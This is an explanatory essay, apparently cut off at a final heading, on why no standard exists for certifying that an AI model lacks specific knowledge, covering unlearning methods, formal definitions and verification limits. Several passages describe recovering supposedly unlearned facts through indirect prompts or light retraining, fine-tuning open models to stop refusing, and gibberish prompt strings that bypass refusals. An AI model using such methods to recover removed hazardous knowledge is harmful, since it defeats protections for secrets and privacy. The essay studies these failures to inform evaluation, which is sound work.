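# Standards for certifying that a neural network lacks specific knowledge, and why none exists

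## What is a certificate of absence, and who would want one?

A certificate of absence is a signed statement by a responsible body that an AI model lacks specific knowledge. It states how confident the body is and which attempts to recover the knowledge the model should withstand. The target knowledge, which can be facts or skills, might be the design of a nuclear weapon, a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, or one person's medical history. Nobody can issue such a certificate under a recognised standard today, because no standards body has set out what evidence would justify one. The demand arises because AI models are files that people copy, sell, publish and carry between buildings, and whatever a model has learned goes with the file.

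### Where a model keeps what it has learned

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Nearly all of it consists of weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained neural network, and a large model has many billions of them. During training, the program assigns a probability to each possible next word in a passage, then adjusts its weights slightly so that the word that actually follows would have been more likely. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. After training, the text can be discarded and the weights remain. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, puts one copy of a model with 70 billion weights at about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. When OpenAI supplied a model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, its representative arrived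 with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to a press account that van der Weij quotes.

A database keeps each record in a known place, so a clerk can find it and delete it, but no index lists which of a neural network's weights hold which fact. During training, each passage changes a large share of the weights, including many that earlier passages changed. By the end, a single fact depends on a great many weights, each of which also contributes to thousands of unrelated sentences.

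*Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes Terrier, a Los Alamos chatbot that searches more than two million documents on the laboratory's classified network and answers with results from the ones that address the question. Terrier's builders had to make sure that each user had the clearance and the need to know for a given file. They could do this because the knowledge stays in the documents, and permissions can be attached to each one. If the laboratory had instead trained a model on the same documents, they would all have influenced the model's weights, and there would be no file to withdraw or permission to check.

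An office can overwrite every sector of a retired hard disk and certify that the data is gone. Overwriting every weight in a neural network would also remove the knowledge, but it would destroy the model. Unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. The most dependable way is to retrain from scratch without the unwanted information, but this costs as much as the original training and works only if every copy and paraphrase of that information has been found. Most methods therefore start from the finished weights. An engineer assembles a forget set, which contains the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which contains data whose influence should be kept. Further training then makes the model's predictions worse on the forget set while holding them steady on the retain set.

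That procedure measures output, which is an imperfect guide to what the weights hold. A model may stop giving a fact because the fact is gone, or because the extra training has steered it towards another answer when the question is worded in a familiar way. In the second case, someone could still recover the fact by asking differently or training the model a little more. Certification is difficult because the two cases can look identical in a conversation.

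### A test is not a certificate

Discussions of what a model knows often confuse several terms, including "test" and "benchmark". A test is one procedure carried out on one model, such as asking about the shape of a component and recording the reply. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tests with common scoring, built to compare models or methods. Neither establishes whether a model lacks the knowledge in question. If a model gets 27 per cent on a set of four-option questions, where guessing would give 25, somebody still has to decide whether 27 is low enough, whether these were the right questions, and whether more persistent questioning would have raised the score.

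A standard settles such matters in advance. It is an agreed procedure with a pass criterion, adopted by a body whose authority the users accept. A certificate is a responsible body's signed verdict, under a standard, on a particular model. The signature establishes who is responsible for a mistake, which a benchmark score does not. A laboratory director could sign a letter declaring a model clean, but without a standard the letter would express only the director's judgement, and another director might judge the same evidence differently.

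### The classified-data case

A model trained on state secrets would make the question urgent. The public record makes it easy to overstate how close anyone has come to building one, because it mixes accounts of *running* models on classified computers with accounts of *training* them on classified data.

US agencies routinely run commercial models on classified systems. In August 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer on a classified network, for studies including plutonium ageing (NNSA, 2025). *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, written a year later by the agency's administrator (Williams, 2026), describes a further step, in which the laboratories loaded a licensed commercial frontier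 model, one of the most capable then available, onto classified machines cut off from outside networks and used it in designing a test vehicle. The Pentagon also uses several companies' models in its classified systems. None of this requires changing a model's weights. A model can read a secret document and answer a question about it, and afterwards the secret is in the document and the record of the conversation, where the ordinary rules for classified material can apply.

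The reports on training describe only plans. On 17 March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models had been allowed to read such data but not to learn from it. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the company's model. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. The Pentagon meant to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The secrets mentioned in the report are surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which are very different from warhead designs.

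Nuclear secrets fall under a different department and have their own legal category, Restricted Data. On 30 June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced, with Amazon Web Services, the first cloud environment with enterprise authorisation to process information at the Secret/Restricted Data level. It will host the agency's first workloads under the Genesis Mission, a White House programme begun in November 2025 to apply AI to science and national security. A model could now in principle be exposed to weapons data at scale in this environment. NNSA said it would be used for product development, digital engineering, simulation, data analytics and, in general terms, support for Genesis, but did not mention training a language model.

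There is plenty of evidence of interest in training AI on classified material. In December 2025 NNSA (2025) asked AI developers, cloud companies and universities what they could offer for developing AI on classified systems and preparing data to train it. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that Genesis is to use AI to go through the Department of Energy's archive, including the results of classified experiments and weapons tests. However, AI can go through an archive, as Terrier does, without learning from it.

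The closest real example is a joint project of the three weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. They use federated training, in which each laboratory trains its own copy of a model on its own data and the copies are then averaged into one, so that the sites exchange weights but not documents. The team took openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 family and one from Nvidia, and trained them further on about two billion tokens (word fragments) of recent scientific papers. A second dataset holds "actual data from three labs", and the initial set includes about 150 million tokens from Sandia. Carlson, who works at Sandia, calls the Department of Energy's data proprietary but does not say whether any of this dataset is classified. An NNSA official quoted in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) said the agency will need to "train,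 and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets".

The March report and the June announcement don't show that anyone has trained a frontier model on nuclear weapons data. Nor does the laboratories' project, because its base models are modest by 2026 standards, whatever the lab data turns out to be. An agency that had trained a frontier model on such data might well keep it secret, so the lack of a public disclosure is weak evidence either way.

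The federated project shows how the need for a certificate would arise, because it already depends on a judgement that weights are safer to share than the documents they were trained on. For now a memorandum of understanding between the three laboratories covers the exchange, and Sandia Lab News lists ensuring that the model does not memorise or replicate the shared data as future research. That may be tolerable among three laboratories under one agency, but it would not be if the weights were going to a university or back to the company that supplied the original model. Two years earlier, Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the Pentagon must protect algorithms trained on its data as well as the data itself, because someone could reverse-engineer the algorithms to reveal the data.

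The less protected setting could be inside the government. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, said of the Pentagon's plan that if the whole department used one model, staff could get answers from it that their clearance did not entitle them to (Engadget, *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*). Changing suppliers would raise the question too. An official told reporters that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models after a contract dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A retired model that has only read secrets as input is still an ordinary commercial model, but if it had been trained on them, somebody would have to guard the weights indefinitely, destroy them, or sign that the secrets were gone.

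If the company still has a copy of the model from before the classified training, going back to it would often be more sensible than seeking a certificate. But this would discard months of valuable training if the secret material went in early. It would also be a poor choice if the model is valuable for what it learned about physics in general from the classified archive, which its owners want to keep while removing the designs. Sometimes no clean copy ever existed, which is the usual position of the other people who would want a certificate.

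### Who else would ask for one

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall them afterwards. A company that serves a model through its own website can later add a filter or close an account. Once the weights are on other people's computers, the developer can do neither, and anyone with modest skill can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Any hazardous knowledge in the weights at release therefore stays available permanently. That knowledge usually came from ordinary public text scattered among trillions of words, so there is no earlier clean copy to fall back on. A developer who has filtered out or unlearned the hazardous knowledge would want to prove it before publishing, and a government worried about the release would want someone other than the developer to check.

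Data-protection regulators face the same question when they enforce individual rights. A person may be entitled to have a company erase what it holds about them, but the company can delete its records and still run a model that will recite the person's address or diagnosis on request. A regulator who has ordered erasure needs a way to verify it, and European authorities have begun to frame a test for whether a model still contains personal data. The target knowledge here may be a single line about one person, and those trying to recover it may be no more sophisticated than a curious neighbour, whereas a weapons laboratory has to assume that a foreign intelligence service will try.

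### Two ways to be wrong

A certifier can mistakenly certify a model that still holds the target knowledge (a false clearance) or reject one that lacks it (a false alarm).

A false certificate does more harm than no certificate, because people act on it. They withdraw the guards and move the model file to an ordinary server, and users stop handling it carefully. If the secret then leaks, no one can make it secret again, and if the weights have been published, no one can find out how many copies exist.

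False alarms also do harm, though they are easy to dismiss. A useful model may be destroyed or locked up, wasting the money and months that went into it. A capable model can fail because it works out from published physics something that is also in a classified report, or because the examiner's question contains most of the answer. If a certifier fails clean models often enough, developers learn not to submit them. And where the target knowledge is secret, announcing that a model failed because its answer matched a classified fact confirms to everyone who saw the answer that it was right.

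A stricter pass mark produces fewer false clearances but more false alarms, so how strict it should be depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability, after all the testing, that the model still holds the knowledge, *B* the harm from a false clearance and *A* the harm from a false alarm. The expected harm is *pB* from certifying and (1 − *p*)*A* from refusing, so certifying is better only when *p* is below *A*/(*A* + *B*). If a leak would be ten times as bad as losing a clean model, the certifier can sign when *p* is below about 9 per cent. If it would be a thousand times as bad, the limit is about 0.1 per cent.

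The value of *p* depends on both the test's error rates and how often the unlearning method succeeds, so a certifier needs to know both. Suppose a test catches 95 of every 100 models that still hold the knowledge and wrongly fails 10 of every 100 that are clean, meaning they do not hold it. If developers submit 200 models and half are clean, the test passes 90 clean models and 5 others, so about one certificate in nineteen is false. If unlearning mostly fails and only 20 of the 200 are clean, the same test passes 18 clean models and 9 others, so one certificate in three is false. A weapons laboratory and a privacy regulator could agree on all these numbers and still need different pass marks, because the harm from a leak differs so much between them.

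## What exactly would the certificate say?

"The model does not know X" can mean at least four things, and the same model can satisfy one meaning and fail another. The claim may be about the model's answers, how hard it would be to recover X, the model's internal activity, or how closely the model resembles one that never saw the data. The error rates above don't reflect these differences because they are based on the assumption that a model either has the target knowledge or does not.

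A harmless invented fact can stand in for X. Suppose the winning marrow at the 1911 Nether Wickle village show weighed 43 pounds, a language model learned this from the show's ledger, and the village wants the fact removed from the model. Suppose also that winning marrows there always weigh a whole number of pounds from 30 to 49, so a blind guess is right one time in twenty.

### Answers, recovery and internal activity

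Under the output definition, a model lacks X if no query within a stated budget makes it reveal X with probability above ε, a small number the certifier chooses beforehand. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, write the condition as Pr[*y* ∈ *Y*(*k*) | *x*] ≤ ε for any query *x*, where *y* is the model's answer, *k* is the knowledge, and *Y*(*k*) is the set of all answers that reveal it. They add that the model's other abilities should stay roughly the same, since a model that produces only gibberish would otherwise qualify.

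Nobody can try every query, so a certificate needs a budget. It must also state whether ε applies to each answer or to the budget as a whole. If each answer independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the marrow's weight, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Whether a model appears to lack a fact can depend heavily on the queries chosen. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the fact to forget is that the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented Taiwanese author, is a civil engineer. A model that had undergone unlearning produced nonsense when asked outright for the father's profession, but gave the right answer when asked about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". Across a benchmark of such invented authors, two existing methods reduced leakage through indirect questions by only 6.7 and 11.2 per cent, while the team's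 own method reduced it by 69.2 per cent. The team's method adds a component that checks each draft answer against a list of forbidden facts and rewrites any answer that leaks one. It does not change the original weights, so anyone who copies them without the added component has the original model.

The recoverability definition deals with that attacker. A model lacks X if nobody within the threat model can restore X with fewer resources than it would take to teach X to a reference model, which is a comparable model that never had it. The threat model sets out the attacker's access, skill, money and time. The comparison is necessary because anyone who knows the marrow's weight can teach it to any model in a few training steps. A tester who knows the answer can teach it to both models and see which learns faster. An attacker who doesn't know it can train the model on other pages about the show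 and see whether "43 pounds" comes back. That would not work on the reference model, whatever resources the attacker had.

Such attacks have succeeded. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes experiments in which a little further training on related but harmless text restored information that had supposedly been removed.

Under the representation definition, a model lacks X if nobody can decode X from the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text. An examiner could train a probe, a small classifier, to decode the winning weights of other years from these numbers, then apply it to a question about 1911. If the probe outputs 43 while the model answers 35, the model still contains the fact.

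### Equivalence to a model that never saw the data

The last definition compares the model with what training would have produced without the ledger. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave it a precise form, which they call certified removal. Training is partly random, because the weights usually start at random values and the documents arrive in a random order. Two runs on the same data therefore give two different models, and the comparison has to be between two ranges of possible models. A removal method achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if both of these inequalities hold:

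P(*M*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) ∈ *T*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*A*(*D* ∖ *x*) ∈ *T*) + δ

P(*A*(*D* ∖ *x*) ∈ *T*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*M*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) ∈ *T*) + δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- *D* is the training data, *x* is the item to remove, and *D* ∖ *x* is the data without it.
- *A* is the training procedure, so *A*(*D* ∖ *x*) is a model that never saw *x*.
- *M* is the removal method. It takes the trained model *A*(*D*), the data and the item, and produces a new model.
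- *T* is any set of possible models, such as all those that give a particular answer to a particular question.
- P is the probability, over the randomness in training and removal, that the resulting model falls in *T*.
- exp(ε) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power ε. It limits how far the two probabilities may differ as a ratio.
- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for cases where that ratio fails.

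The inequalities must hold for every dataset, every item and every set *T*. This means that no property can be much more or less common among models that went through removal than among models that never saw the item.

For the marrow, let *T* be the models that answer "43 pounds" when asked directly for its weight, and let δ be zero. Retraining without the ledger produces such a model by luck in 5 per cent of runs. With ε = 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so removal may produce such a model in at most 5.5 per cent of runs, which is close to the rate from guessing. With ε = 5, exp(ε) is about 148, so the first inequality sets a limit of 742 per cent, which rules nothing out. The second inequality does set a limit when applied to the models that give any *other* answer. Retraining produces those in 95 per cent of runs, so removal must produce them in at least 95/148, or 0.64 per cent. A method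 could therefore leave the marrow's weight intact in 99.4 per cent of runs and still meet the definition at ε = 5.

A large ε is less permissive when the fact is hard to guess. If X were a nine-digit number that a retrained model would output once in a billion runs, ε = 5 would allow the model to output it after removal in about one run in seven million. The weak point is then δ, because the formula adds it however unlikely the fact is. A δ of 0.00001 raises the limit to about one run in 100,000.

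Guo and colleagues give an example that shows why a simpler requirement, that the weights end up close to those of a retrained model, is not enough. In a very simple model with a separate weight for each training example, the weight is exactly zero if the example was absent. If a removal method leaves that weight at 0.0001, the model is very close to a retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weight can tell that the example was there.

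Certified removal is a property of a method over many runs, so examining one finished model cannot establish it. Guo and colleagues proved this property for a method for linear classifiers, which are far simpler than language models.

### The adversary's advantage

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, turn the comparison into a game, in the way that cryptographers define the security of a code. It has three steps:

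1. A random split divides a dataset into a retain set, a forget set, and a test set of the same size as the forget set.
2. The challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then applies an unlearning method to remove the forget set. The model never sees the test set.
3. A hidden coin toss decides whether the adversary receives examples from the forget set or the test set. The adversary may query the unlearned model, and must guess which set the examples came from.

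The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "forget set" when that is correct and how often it gives that answer when it is wrong, averaged over all possible splits. An advantage of 1 means the adversary is always right, while 0 means its guesses carry no information about which examples the model once trained on.

A model retrained on the retain set alone gives every adversary an advantage of exactly zero. Swapping the forget and test sets in any split does not change the retrained model, which depends only on the retain set. The adversary sees the same examples and the same model, so it makes the same guesses, but the correct answers are reversed. An equal loss on the swapped split therefore cancels any gain on the original. Many earlier evaluations used a single split, on which an adversary's chance bias towards certain examples could make even a retrained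 model appear to contain information about the forget set.

Trying every split would take far too long, so Tu and colleagues use one split and its mirror image, which still ensures a score of 0 against a retrained model. They prove that with two overlapping splits chosen at random, some adversary could score 1 even against a retrained model.

The game also gives ε a practical meaning. Certified removal limits the advantage to 2 × (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(exp(ε) + 1)). With δ at zero, this limit is about 0.10 for ε = 0.1 and 1.97 for ε = 5. Since no advantage can exceed 1, the limit guarantees nothing once ε passes about 1.1.

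The definition covers the best possible adversary, but an experiment can use only existing ones. Tu and colleagues score unlearning as 1 minus the advantage of the strongest adversary available. In their tests on image classifiers, retraining scored 0.993, close to the ideal of 1. A model that had undergone no unlearning still scored 0.587, which they attribute partly to weak attacks. A model can therefore score fairly well just because the attacks were weak.

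### One fact, three models

The definitions give conflicting verdicts on three versions of the marrow model:

- The filtered model has its original weights, plus a program that replaces any answer containing the marrow's weight.
- The silent model has really lost the number, but unlearning has also made it go silent at any mention of Nether Wickle.
- The retrained model never saw the ledger. It did train on a newspaper report that the 1910 winner weighed 38 pounds, and on a letter saying that the 1911 winner beat it by five.

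| Model | Output | Recoverability, if the attacker has the weights | Representation | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Silent | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Retrained | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

An attacker who has the filtered model's weights can run them without the filter. The silent model fails equivalence because a model that had never seen the ledger would guess a number, so the silence is a sign that the information was once there. The retrained model satisfies equivalence, but it will still add 38 and 5 if asked.

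Real unlearning leaves marks like the silent model's. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with three groups of similar questions, about forgotten, retained and never-seen material. After unlearning, the model's internal activity was still similar for the retained and never-seen groups but clearly different for the forgotten group. The model had learned to treat the forgotten material as a cue to give bad answers.

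Criteria disagree often enough that *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, treats the lack of an agreed definition as a basic problem of the field. It reports that a model can pass one check and fail another, and warns that a company could publish only the results that suit it. Only four of the twelve kinds of check it compares offer a mathematical guarantee, and all four need access to the model's internals and scale badly to large models.

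In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced such a disagreement. They set out to make a ten-class image classifier forget one class. They froze every layer except the last, then trained that layer for 6.2 seconds to answer as though the class did not exist. The result beat five published unlearning methods on a standard test of whether a model has seen particular pictures, although the other layers were unchanged. The team then replaced the last layer of models made with published methods and trained the new layer on 2 per cent of the data. Some of these models regained more than 82 per cent accuracy on the forgotten class.

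A model retrained without those pictures reached up to 41 per cent in the same test. Learning from other pictures evidently helps a network with a class it has never seen. The pass mark for representation should therefore be the reference model's score, because requiring that nothing be decodable would also fail models that never saw the pictures.

### Removing data and removing knowledge

The marrow model still had the knowledge after it was retrained without the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that, in general, removing information from a model's weights guarantees nothing about its outputs, because generative models generalise beyond their training data. Often the knowledge survives because the data was never fully removed. Xue and colleagues note that real datasets are full of duplicates and near-duplicates from different sources, so a company can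 delete one record on request while the same information remains in another.

The reverse also happens. Unlearning might erase the number 43 but leave the ledger's other effects on the model, such as how the model spells local surnames. The village would have what it wanted, but an adversary could still tell that the ledger had been in the training data.

The distinction matters much more for hazardous knowledge than it did when unlearning was mainly a way to honour the European right to be forgotten, where the target is a set of identifiable records. Barez, Fu and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) that unlearning is most workable for privacy and has basic limits as a way to control what a model can do.

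They argue in part that dangerous knowledge is usually dual-use, meaning it serves both good and bad ends. Details of a software vulnerability help the engineer who repairs it as well as the intruder. Removing them from a model deprives the engineer of a useful tool, and may also leave the model unable to recognise a similar flaw in code it writes.

The rest of the argument is that a model may be able to recover a lost capability by recombining what it still knows. A fact may come from a few identifiable documents, but a capability draws on many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless. A model that has lost every description of a particular exploit may still work it out from ordinary programming knowledge, and one that has lost a chemical synthesis may find another route from general chemistry. No forget set can list the documents responsible for a capability, because it doesn't depend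 on particular documents. Barez and colleagues conclude that an evaluation should check whether the model could use its remaining knowledge to rebuild what was removed, as well as whether it can still repeat the original.

How far this applies depends on whether the target fact can be derived from what the model retains. The marrow's weight can be found by adding figures from two retained documents, but the name of the gardener's cat can't be worked out once every mention is gone. A weapons archive presumably holds both kinds of fact. A good physicist could derive some of them from published work, but nobody could derive others, such as the result of a particular test. Unlearning has a much better chance of removing the underivable facts. Removing the derivable ones requires damaging the model's ability to do physics, and the share of facts that are derivable grows as models get better at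 reasoning.

A certifier therefore has to choose whether to certify that the model bears no trace of certain documents or that it cannot supply certain knowledge, whatever its source. A model that derives a secret from published physics can satisfy the first claim but not the second. A security officer who wants to know whether the archive leaked may need only the first. A government worried about a published model that could help someone make a pathogen needs the second.

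### The blanks to fill

A completed certificate for the marrow might read:

> The Nether Wickle Records Board certifies that the model whose weights have the fingerprint 7f3a09 does not contain the winning marrow's weight from the 1911 show. A professional engineer who does not know the answer, given the model's weights, £10,000 and one month, will name the correct figure at most 2 percentage points more often than with the reference model. The Board has 95 per cent confidence in this statement. The certificate lapses on 1 March 2028, or as soon as anyone changes the model's weights.

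The target has to be specific enough for two examiners to agree on which answers reveal it. "43 pounds" clearly reveals it and "heavier than the year before" clearly doesn't, but someone has to decide whether "a little over 40" does. The certificate must also state whether it certifies that data is absent or that knowledge is absent. If the target is secret, its description will have to go in a classified annex.

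The threat model largely determines which definition applies. If people can reach the model only through a company's website, a limit on outputs within a query budget may be enough. Ren and colleagues suggest that hiding knowledge may suffice for filtering harmful content, while data-protection law may demand its removal. Their suggestion is reasonable while a developer controls access, but once the weights are public, only a definition based on recoverability is adequate. The marrow certificate excludes attackers who already have the answer, because they could teach it to any model.

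The threshold, which is easily confused with confidence, is how much leakage the certificate allows, here 2 percentage points above the reference model. Confidence is how sure the Board is that the true leakage is below the threshold. A threshold set without a reference model can be impossible to meet. If the Board had required the model to name the right weight less than 1 per cent of the time, a clean model guessing at random would have failed, because it would be right 5 per cent of the time.

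The certificate has to specify the exact version of the model because small changes can undo unlearning. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which further training on a small amount of harmless, unrelated text brought hazardous knowledge back. The certificate can identify the weight file by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if any weight changes. If the promise depends on a filter or other added software, the certificate has to identify that too.

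The certificate would need an expiry date, even though the file never changes, because it is also a claim about attackers, whose methods improve and whose computing gets cheaper. New publications are another reason. If next year a local historian publishes the 1910 weight and the winning margin, an attacker could give both to a model that had never seen either, and it would do the arithmetic.

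## Can absence be proved from the weights?

In general, absence can't be proved from the weights. A certificate of absence covers every attack within its threat model, so one successful attack refutes it, but no finite number of failed attacks proves it. If a prompt that doesn't contain the answer makes the model state the marrow's weight, the examiner can record the prompt, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it again. An examiner who tries 10,000 prompts without success has learned only about those prompts, and another might still work.

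One right answer proves little if a clean model could have guessed it, as with the marrow's weight. It also may not invalidate a certificate that allows a small rate of leakage.

### How many prompts there are

A language model receives text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴⁵⁰, possible prompts of 100 tokens (about 75 English words). If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tried fewer than 10¹⁰⁷.

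Most of these prompts are gibberish, but leaving them out would still leave too many to test. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ prompts would remain. An examiner also can't safely ignore gibberish, because automated attacks have found meaningless-looking strings that make models answer questions they would otherwise refuse.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that an examiner who can only ask a model questions may need a number of queries proportional to the number of possible prompts to guarantee anything about every prompt up to a given length. Two models could behave identically on every prompt but one, and the examiner couldn't tell them apart without trying that prompt.

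Attackers can't search the whole space either, but they need only one prompt that works, may start with a good hint, and can use the weights to guide the search. In practice, it matters whether anyone could find such a prompt, which depends partly on the attackers.

### What a verifier proves

A proof can establish a claim about more cases than anyone could test. For example, a line of algebra proves that the sum of any two odd numbers is even. Formal verification tries to do the same for a neural network by reasoning from its weights. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines the verifier's task as deciding whether the output has a stated property for every input in a stated region. The verifier searches for a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

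*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of 45 small networks from a prototype system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. One proof shows, for example, that a network will always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. It covers every combination of speed and course in the region, which test flights could not do.

Most current verifiers calculate limits on what each layer can output. In a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, *x* and *y* each lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes *a* = *x* + *y* and *b* = *x* − *y*, then adds *a* and *b*. A verifier that tracks only ranges finds that *a* and *b* each lie between −2 and 2, so it calculates that their sum lies between −4 and 4. The sum is actually 2*x*, which never exceeds 2. The verifier therefore can't prove that the output never exceeds 3, even though this is true,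 and returns "unknown". It can prove this by splitting the input region into four according to the signs of *x* and *y*, because the calculated upper limit in each quarter is at most 3. Larger networks need far more splitting.

### Why the work grows so fast

Katz and colleagues studied networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU has two possible states: it passes on a positive number unchanged or replaces a negative one with zero. Once a verifier fixes the state of every unit, the whole network reduces to simple linear arithmetic. But *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units in each aircraft network.

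A cleverer method can skip most of these combinations in practice, but no known method is fast for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of equally hard problems. No known method is always fast for any of them, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. One of these problems asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of logical conditions. An engineer can build a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only if the inputs encode a solution, so proving that the output never reaches 1 amounts to proving that no solution exists.

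NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular network. Katz and colleagues got their proofs because many of the 300 units didn't matter to the question. Language models also contain operations other than ReLUs, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin consider networks with smoother units at least as hard to verify.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

An annual competition tracks the state of the art in neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. In the following year's competition, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), so verifiers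 work well on the networks they are built for.

The largest network in the 2026 competition is an image classifier with 138 million weights, taken from a 2022 benchmark. That benchmark's problems concern small changes to the pixels of particular pictures. A separate benchmark covers transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Its designers deliberately kept its two image classifiers shallow and narrow, with at most 76,000 weights each. A language model with 70 billion weights is about 500 times as large as the 138-million-weight classifier and 900,000 times as large as those transformers.

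In one benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a second network with about 4,000 weights classifies the list. The verifier examines only the second network, so the proof doesn't cover the language model.

Work outside the competition has covered small language models, but its claims are narrow. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a check of whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, predicts the same next token when the numbers that represent a given text shift very slightly. At a shift of 0.002, the check confirmed this in 40 per cent of cases, using a safety margin wide enough to avoid wrong verdicts in the experiments. *BlockCert* (2025) offers certificates for parts of a model with 1.1 billion weights and explicitly claims no guarantee for all possible inputs.

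The asymmetry between presence and absence also affects verifiers. When tools in the competition disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that breaks the property, and the organisers check that input by running the network. They have no equally simple way to check a report that no such input exists. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring tools to supply checkable proofs.

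These size limits could change quickly. The tool that came second in 2026 took two months to build, and its makers used an AI coding agent to write it. But even a much faster verifier would need a precise statement to prove.

### "Reveals X" has no formal definition

That statement is easy to write for the aircraft networks. Their inputs are physical measurements, their outputs are scores for five possible instructions, and the property is an inequality between numbers. No such inequality captures "reveals the marrow's weight". A list of forbidden phrases might include "43 pounds", "forty-three" and "19.5 kilograms", but miss "three stone one" or "the prime number between 41 and 47". A weapon design or a laboratory method is even harder to specify, because an answer can help someone considerably without containing any particular phrase.

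Nobody has a general method for closing this gap. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds no system that can turn ambiguous requirements in ordinary language into formal specifications known to be correct and complete across open-ended tasks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) grades safety specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Handwritten formal rules for a few tractable properties are at level 3. "Reveals X" is probably at level 2 for now, where a black-box AI system interprets a rule written in ordinary language.

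A certifier could use an AI judge to decide which answers reveal X, and then try to prove that the model never produces one. The proof would cover only the answers the judge recognises, so the certificate could be wrong wherever the judge is. The judge would also need to contain the secret to recognise it, so a weapons laboratory would have to guard a second model.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, acknowledge that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", so they use an imperfect automatic checker and make every guarantee relative to it. For a single prompt, their program treats the model's possible answers as a branching tree. It repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished branch and adds up the probabilities of the finished answers that the checker passes and of those it fails. Suppose answers that omit the marrow's weight account for 90 per cent of the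 probability, answers that state it account for 2 per cent, and the program has not explored the other 8. The probability of an answer that the checker would count as a leak is then certainly between 2 and 10 per cent.

This works on models with 4 to 70 billion weights because the program runs the model on one prompt at a time instead of analyzing all prompts at once. In one experiment, the program searched answers of at most 16 tokens for any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. Two other experiments, on insecure code and toxic language, allowed 32 tokens and took about two minutes per prompt.

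The guarantees are still much weaker than a weapons laboratory would need. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if at least 90 per cent of the probability falls on acceptable answers, so a "safe" prompt could still have a one in ten chance of producing a bad answer. They tested one 30-billion-weight model on 300 prompts designed to draw out toxic language. Even with that threshold, the program classed 93 prompts as risky and 74 as safe, and could not classify the other 133. Longer answers take more computation to check, so the method could check for a leaked number far more easily than for a leaked design.

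### When the developer is dishonest

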